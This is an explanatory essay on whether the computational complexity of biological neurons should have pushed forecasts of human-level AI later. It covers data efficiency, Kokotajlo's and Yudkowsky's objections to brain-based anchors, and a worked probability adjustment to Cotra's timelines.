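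The brain might also have a better learning rule, but Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop backpropagation, suggested in 2023 that backpropagation may pack more knowledge into each connection. Language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet they stored far more facts than any person does. Hinton has also pointed out that people have about 1e14 synapses but live for only about 1e9 seconds, which leaves 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. A learning rule suited to that ratio could use connections less efficiently but get more out of each experience.

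On that view, people learn from little data partly because they have so many connections. A teenager has about 600,000 synapses for every token heard, while Llama 3.1-405B has one parameter for every 40 tokens of training text. Kim and colleagues tested models with up to seven parameters per token. As long as they penalised large weights, bigger models made better predictions, following the formula

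loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where loss measures how badly the model predicts text and N is the number of parameters in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is already within 0.04 of its limit. Adding connections therefore helps, but with this training method even an infinite number would bring little further improvement.

People may also reuse their experience. During sleep, the hippocampus replays patterns of activity from the day, which could provide extra practice without new data. The experiments with repeated text are a rough analogy. Plain repetition eventually does harm, but Mandal and colleagues' method gained almost thirteenfold. How much the brain gains depends on how it selects and changes what it replays.

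Children also choose much of their experience by asking questions and looking at whatever interests them. BabyLM tried a simple version of this in 2025 by letting models learn from a larger model's feedback on their writing. The winner averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, lower than the best models trained without such feedback. But responding to feedback isn't much like choosing what to learn. Bazin and colleagues report that ordering texts from easy to hard doesn't reliably help, while ordering them by their effect on the model makes a substantial difference.

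### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true together, so the most useful experiments would change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Possible experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Complex dendrites | Train dendritic and ordinary networks on less and less data, with equal compute | The dendritic networks' lead grows as the data shrink |
| Inborn structure | Build structure into a network before it sees any language | It needs far less text |
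| Built-in rewards | Add objectives, keeping the network and data the same | It learns more from the same data |
| A better learning rule | Replace backpropagation in the same network | It learns more from few examples |
| Replay during sleep | Disrupt replay in animals without waking them | They need many more trials |
| Chosen experience | Give one learner a recording of what another chose to see | The passive learner does much worse |
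| Many connections | Add parameters, keeping the data fixed | Performance keeps improving well beyond current limits |

Researchers have begun testing whether inborn structure reduces the data needed to learn a language. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes a BabyLM entry trained on structured data before English, Dutch or Chinese. The initial training loosely imitates evolution. If it greatly reduced the amount of text the model needed, that would show that the right starting point matters.

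The role of dendrites is harder to test in animals. Blocking NMDA receptors would suppress many dendritic spikes, but it would impair learning even if the spikes contributed nothing, because synapses also need these receptors to change their strength. To test whether animals need more trials to learn without dendritic spikes, an experimenter would have to suppress the spikes while leaving the synapses able to change.

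## Should these arguments have pushed AI forecasts later?

These arguments should have pushed forecasts only slightly later. The complexity of neurons was a good reason to give some probability to very high compute requirements, which makes a very late date for human-level AI more likely. It did not justify treating a late date as the most likely one, because that also requires assumptions about software and economics that no experiment on neurons can test. For example, if a forecaster had raised the probability of needing more than 1e21 FLOP/s from 10 to 25 per cent, a median date of 2052 would have moved to about 2057, or to 2068 on the harshest assumption. The 2021 paper on single neurons did not justify raising the probability that much.

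### Four premises

The argument for distant AI works only if all four of its premises are true. The table shows who can test each premise and what evidence forecasters had at the time.

| Premise | Field that can test it | By 2015 | By the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons compute a great deal | Neuroscience | Dendritic spikes sharpen responses in living mice | A seven-layer network imitates a simulated neuron, which implies 2e21 FLOP/s for the brain |
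| Intelligence depends on that computation | Neuroscience and computer science | Almost no direct tests | A model dendritic tree classifies images about as well as three simple units |
| Machines can't do the same work with less | Computer science | Programs label photographs but do little else | GPT-3 writes fluent text on less than 1e14 FLOP/s but can't do most jobs |
| Affordable compute grows slowly | Economics and engineering | Dettmers considers doubling times from 13 months to 3 years | Cotra expects effective compute to grow about 2.5-fold a year |

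In 2015 the weakest premise was that neurons compute as much as Dettmers thought. His figure of 1e21 FLOP/s came from treating neurons as convolutional filters, not from a measurement. Some people who expected early dates had also considered dendrites. Carlsmith notes that in 2005 Kurzweil gave an upper estimate of 1e19 calculations per second for simulating an individual personality. That estimate included 1,000 calculations per spike through a synapse to cover interactions within dendrites, yet it was a hundredth of Dettmers's figure.

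By 2021 there was much better evidence that neurons are hard to imitate, but weaker evidence than before that machines need to imitate them. Far smaller models that match the seven-layer network didn't appear until 2023, but the network's designers had already called its size an upper bound.

### What birds said about aeroplanes

In January 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who studies AI timelines, attacked the step from a complicated brain to distant AI. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that the brain's complexity is "almost zero evidence" that transformative AI will be hard to build. Suppose it took only a simple artificial network ten times the size of a brain. Human brains would still look just as complicated as they do, because evolution had its own reasons for making them so:

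- A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth and movement harder, so evolution favoured clever ways to do more with a small one.
- A longer childhood would provide more experience to learn from but also more chances to die, so evolution built in instincts.
- Evolution tests millions of individuals over many generations anyway, so it finds intricate improvements at little extra cost.
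- Some of the brain's structure may exist to make people want things that help them reproduce, not to make them more capable.

If the brain would look the same whether AI was easy or hard to build, its appearance can't help anyone decide between the two.

Kokotajlo uses the example of flight. In the late 1800s, a sceptic could have listed many things about birds that nobody understood, such as how they soar without flapping or steer in gusts, but engineers built aeroplanes anyway. Kokotajlo suspected that the limiting factor had been engine power per unit of weight. To check this, his research assistant collected figures for historical engines. Engines improved steadily, and powered flight arrived at about the time they matched bird muscle by this measure. On this reading, the decade of the first powered flight depended on engine progress, and insight and experiment decided who made it.

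Kokotajlo calls the precedent weak evidence, since it is only one case and others might have gone differently. Another problem is that nobody can measure the brain's compute directly, whereas engineers could measure the power of bird muscle and so knew what their engines had to match. If each neuron does the useful work of a thousand simple units, a network with as many connections as a brain does not match the brain's compute. Neuron complexity therefore casts doubt on the measurement his comparison relies on, besides adding to the mysteries about the brain.

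Kokotajlo also says that a good argument for delay would have to show that some property of the brain is probably necessary for transformative AI, and that developers won't find a way to reproduce it soon after they can train very large networks. His example is the ability to learn from little data. An AI that learns slowly might never be able to run a company, because the company's circumstances would change before the AI had enough experience. Larger networks need less data, but the reduction might not be enough. He thinks this is a good argument but isn't persuaded, partly because someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case that controlling an aircraft was too hard. The surrogate-network paper doesn't argue either point about dendrites.

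### Can any brain estimate date AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, went further and rejected using biology at all to predict when AI will arrive. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because people can easily see that brains and computers use energy differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they know less about how it is used.

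In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first, and a better estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't provide the other two. This objection applies equally to Moravec's early date and Dettmers's late one.

Yudkowsky is also confident that a mind can run on less computation than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do most of its work in parallel, whereas a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can always work through parallel steps in turn, but serial steps can't always be done in parallel. This shows that some tasks take less computation on a chip, but not that the cortex's tasks are among them, and artificial networks also do most of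 their arithmetic in parallel.

He adds that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. But that figure seems to assume a low estimate of how much the brain computes. The brain's 20 watts could erase at most 7e21 bits a second, and dividing that by half a million gives about 1e16, close to a count of the spikes passing through synapses each second. Someone who thinks dendrites do most of the brain's computing would not accept the figure.

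Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's report sets a soft upper limit instead of predicting a date. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument and responded that the compute-heavy route in the report might not work at any size. He suspected that GPT-style networks would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to them would probably work, given decades of further innovation.

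The two also disagreed about methods that need less compute. Karnofsky wouldn't bet on AI software in the coming decades being well over 100 times as efficient as the brain. That doubt matters much more if neuron complexity turns out to be useful, because if the brain made good use of 1e21 FLOP/s, a machine 100 times as efficient would still need 1e19 FLOP/s.

Events have supported parts of both positions. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, no new approach had replaced deep learning by early 2026, so Yudkowsky's main reason for distrusting the method has not been borne out. But he also argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median, through either existing methods or new ones found in the meantime, and that now looks right.

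### The only working example

The best reply to both Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky is that, in 2021, the brain was the only system known to have general intelligence. Nobody had built a machine that could do everything a person can, with 1e15 FLOP/s or any other amount of compute. If the brain used a million times more computation than people thought, then the amount known to be enough for general intelligence was also a million times higher.

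A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue makes an extreme version of this argument, suggesting that AI might require simulating every neurotransmitter. Yudkowsky finds that absurd. He is more open to modest surprises, such as the slow strengthening of synapses turning out to need a lot of computation. Paul Christiano's view, as Carlsmith reports it, also supports the reply. Christiano expected the brain to perform at least some tasks with nearly the best possible efficiency while using most of its resources. For those tasks, a machine might need about as much compute as the brain.

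Still, the reply is about how much compute is known to be enough, and doesn't rule out succeeding with less. The lack of a machine that worked with less was also weak evidence in 2021 that less would fail, because hardly anyone had tried. Kokotajlo put the largest network of the time at a thousandth of the brain's size, so its failure to match people was weak evidence of what a network a thousand times larger could do.

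So a forecaster in 2021 had good reason to consider very high compute requirements possible, but the reply gives much less reason to change the central estimate.

### From 10 to 25 per cent

How much a higher brain estimate should change a forecast depends on the probability it gets and on what happens if it is right. In 2020 Carlsmith gave less than 10 per cent to a requirement above 1e21 FLOP/s. Suppose a forecaster starts at exactly 10 per cent and adopts Cotra's dates as *Biological Anchors* gives them: a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. The chance of AI by year t is then

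P(t) = (1 − p) × L(t) + p × H(t)

where p is the probability that the requirement is above 1e21. L(t) is the chance of AI by year t if the requirement is lower, and H(t) is the chance if it is higher.

The harshest assumption is that a requirement above 1e21 rules out AI before 2100, so H is zero until then. Raising p from 0.10 to 0.25 then multiplies the probability of AI by any earlier date by 0.75/0.90, or five sixths. A milder assumption is that the higher requirement delays AI by 15 years, roughly the time compute would take to grow a millionfold at the rate Cotra expected. The table interpolates linearly between her three dates.

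| Forecast | By 2031 | By 2052 | By 2100 | After 2100 or never | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, p = 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 20% | 2052 |
| p = 25%, 15-year delay | 8% | 46% | 79% | 21% | 2057 |
| p = 25%, no AI before 2100 | 8% | 42% | 67% | 33% | 2068 |

The late tail grows a lot only if a high compute requirement makes AI nearly impossible this century, and whether it does depends on how fast compute grows. If the requirement instead delays AI by 15 years, the tail hardly changes. Both shifts in the median are probably too large, because real forecasts usually rise more steeply just after the median than a straight line does.

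Raising p from 10 to 25 per cent also takes strong evidence. The odds go from 1:9 to 1:3, so the 2021 result would have to be three times as likely if the requirement is above 1e21 as if it isn't. But researchers who train a network to copy a complicated simulation will probably get a large network either way. If the result is only 1.2 times as likely, p rises to about 12 per cent, and the median moves by less than two years even on the harshest assumption.

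Splitting the 10 per cent into premises gives a similar answer. A forecaster might reach it with an 80 per cent chance that imitating the brain's neurons takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s, a 50 per cent chance that, if so, intelligence depends on that computation, and a 25 per cent chance that machines then have no way to achieve intelligence with less compute. Even if a perfect experiment on neurons raised the 80 per cent to 100, the total would rise only to 12.5 per cent. To reach 25 per cent, the forecaster would also have to double the combined probability of the other two premises, and the 2021 paper gave no reason to do that.

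Anyone who had started from Carlsmith's estimate risked counting the evidence twice, because he had already considered the preprint, which contained the main result. He called it suggestive but not strong on its own, because it was a single unpublished study, a smaller network might do as well, and the network had to predict voltage and individual spikes very precisely. Publication in a journal resolved only the concern that the study was unpublished. People who had given no probability to high compute requirements had the most reason to change their forecasts.

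### What neuroscientists could tell a forecaster

The experts Carlsmith interviewed disagreed about how much detail matters. Several thought that models simpler than the Hodgkin–Huxley equations would be enough. Anthony Zador, for example, favoured something like an integrate-and-fire neuron. Others were unsure or leaned towards higher estimates. Carlsmith's impression was that a large share of computational neuroscientists with a definite opinion, perhaps most, would prefer the simpler models, but he did not survey them.

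Experts often drew opposite conclusions from the same facts:

- **Evolution.** Adam Marblestone expected evolution to have reused simple, reliable parts, which have to work without every molecule mattering. Erik De Schutter replied to this kind of argument that evolution works by adding complexity, and that there are good reasons for the complexity it has added.
- **The nematode worm.** Researchers have had a map of its 302 neurons since 1986 but still can't reproduce most of its behaviour. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating it, doubted that very simple neuron models would be enough. Marblestone blamed the difficulty of finding the right settings for each neuron.
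- **Successful simple models.** Larson warned that these may come from the circuits that happen to be easy to model. Marblestone thought they came from the circuits that are easiest to reach with electrodes.

According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone's best guess was 10 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, and he said that a figure in the thousands would be very strange. He also thought there was a real chance that his estimates rested on some basic mistake. He didn't expect many neuroscientists to ever agree on a figure, because the field is so broad that experimenters may know little about theories of computation and theorists may know little about cells.

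Carlsmith admits that his sample probably leaned towards low estimates, because it depended on who was willing to talk to him, whom other experts recommended and who had professional connections to his circle. Many of the experts told him that opinions on this question, sometimes including their own, came partly from gut feeling, the tradition they had trained in, or wanting their research to be important or feasible. For example, researchers who study dendrites may be inclined to think dendrites matter, while those who build large simulations may prefer to think they can be left out.

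Much of the disagreement was about who had the burden of proof. Some experts started with simple models and wanted evidence that more detail was necessary, while others started with the full biology and wanted evidence that some of it could be left out. Either approach can be sensible in neuroscience, but a forecaster can't wait for the evidence and has to put a probability on how the research will turn out.

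Carlsmith asked these experts about compute, not dates, so their answers don't show whether neuroscientists forecast AI better or worse than other people. Their training is more useful for judging what neurons do than for judging whether a machine needs to do the same. They may also be inclined to think it does. Kokotajlo quotes jylin04's observation that academics with a background in neuroscience or cognitive science tended to think developers would have to build in a lot of structure borrowed from the brain. OpenAI was betting that large networks could start from random weights and learn the rest, which has proved right for programming and mathematics.
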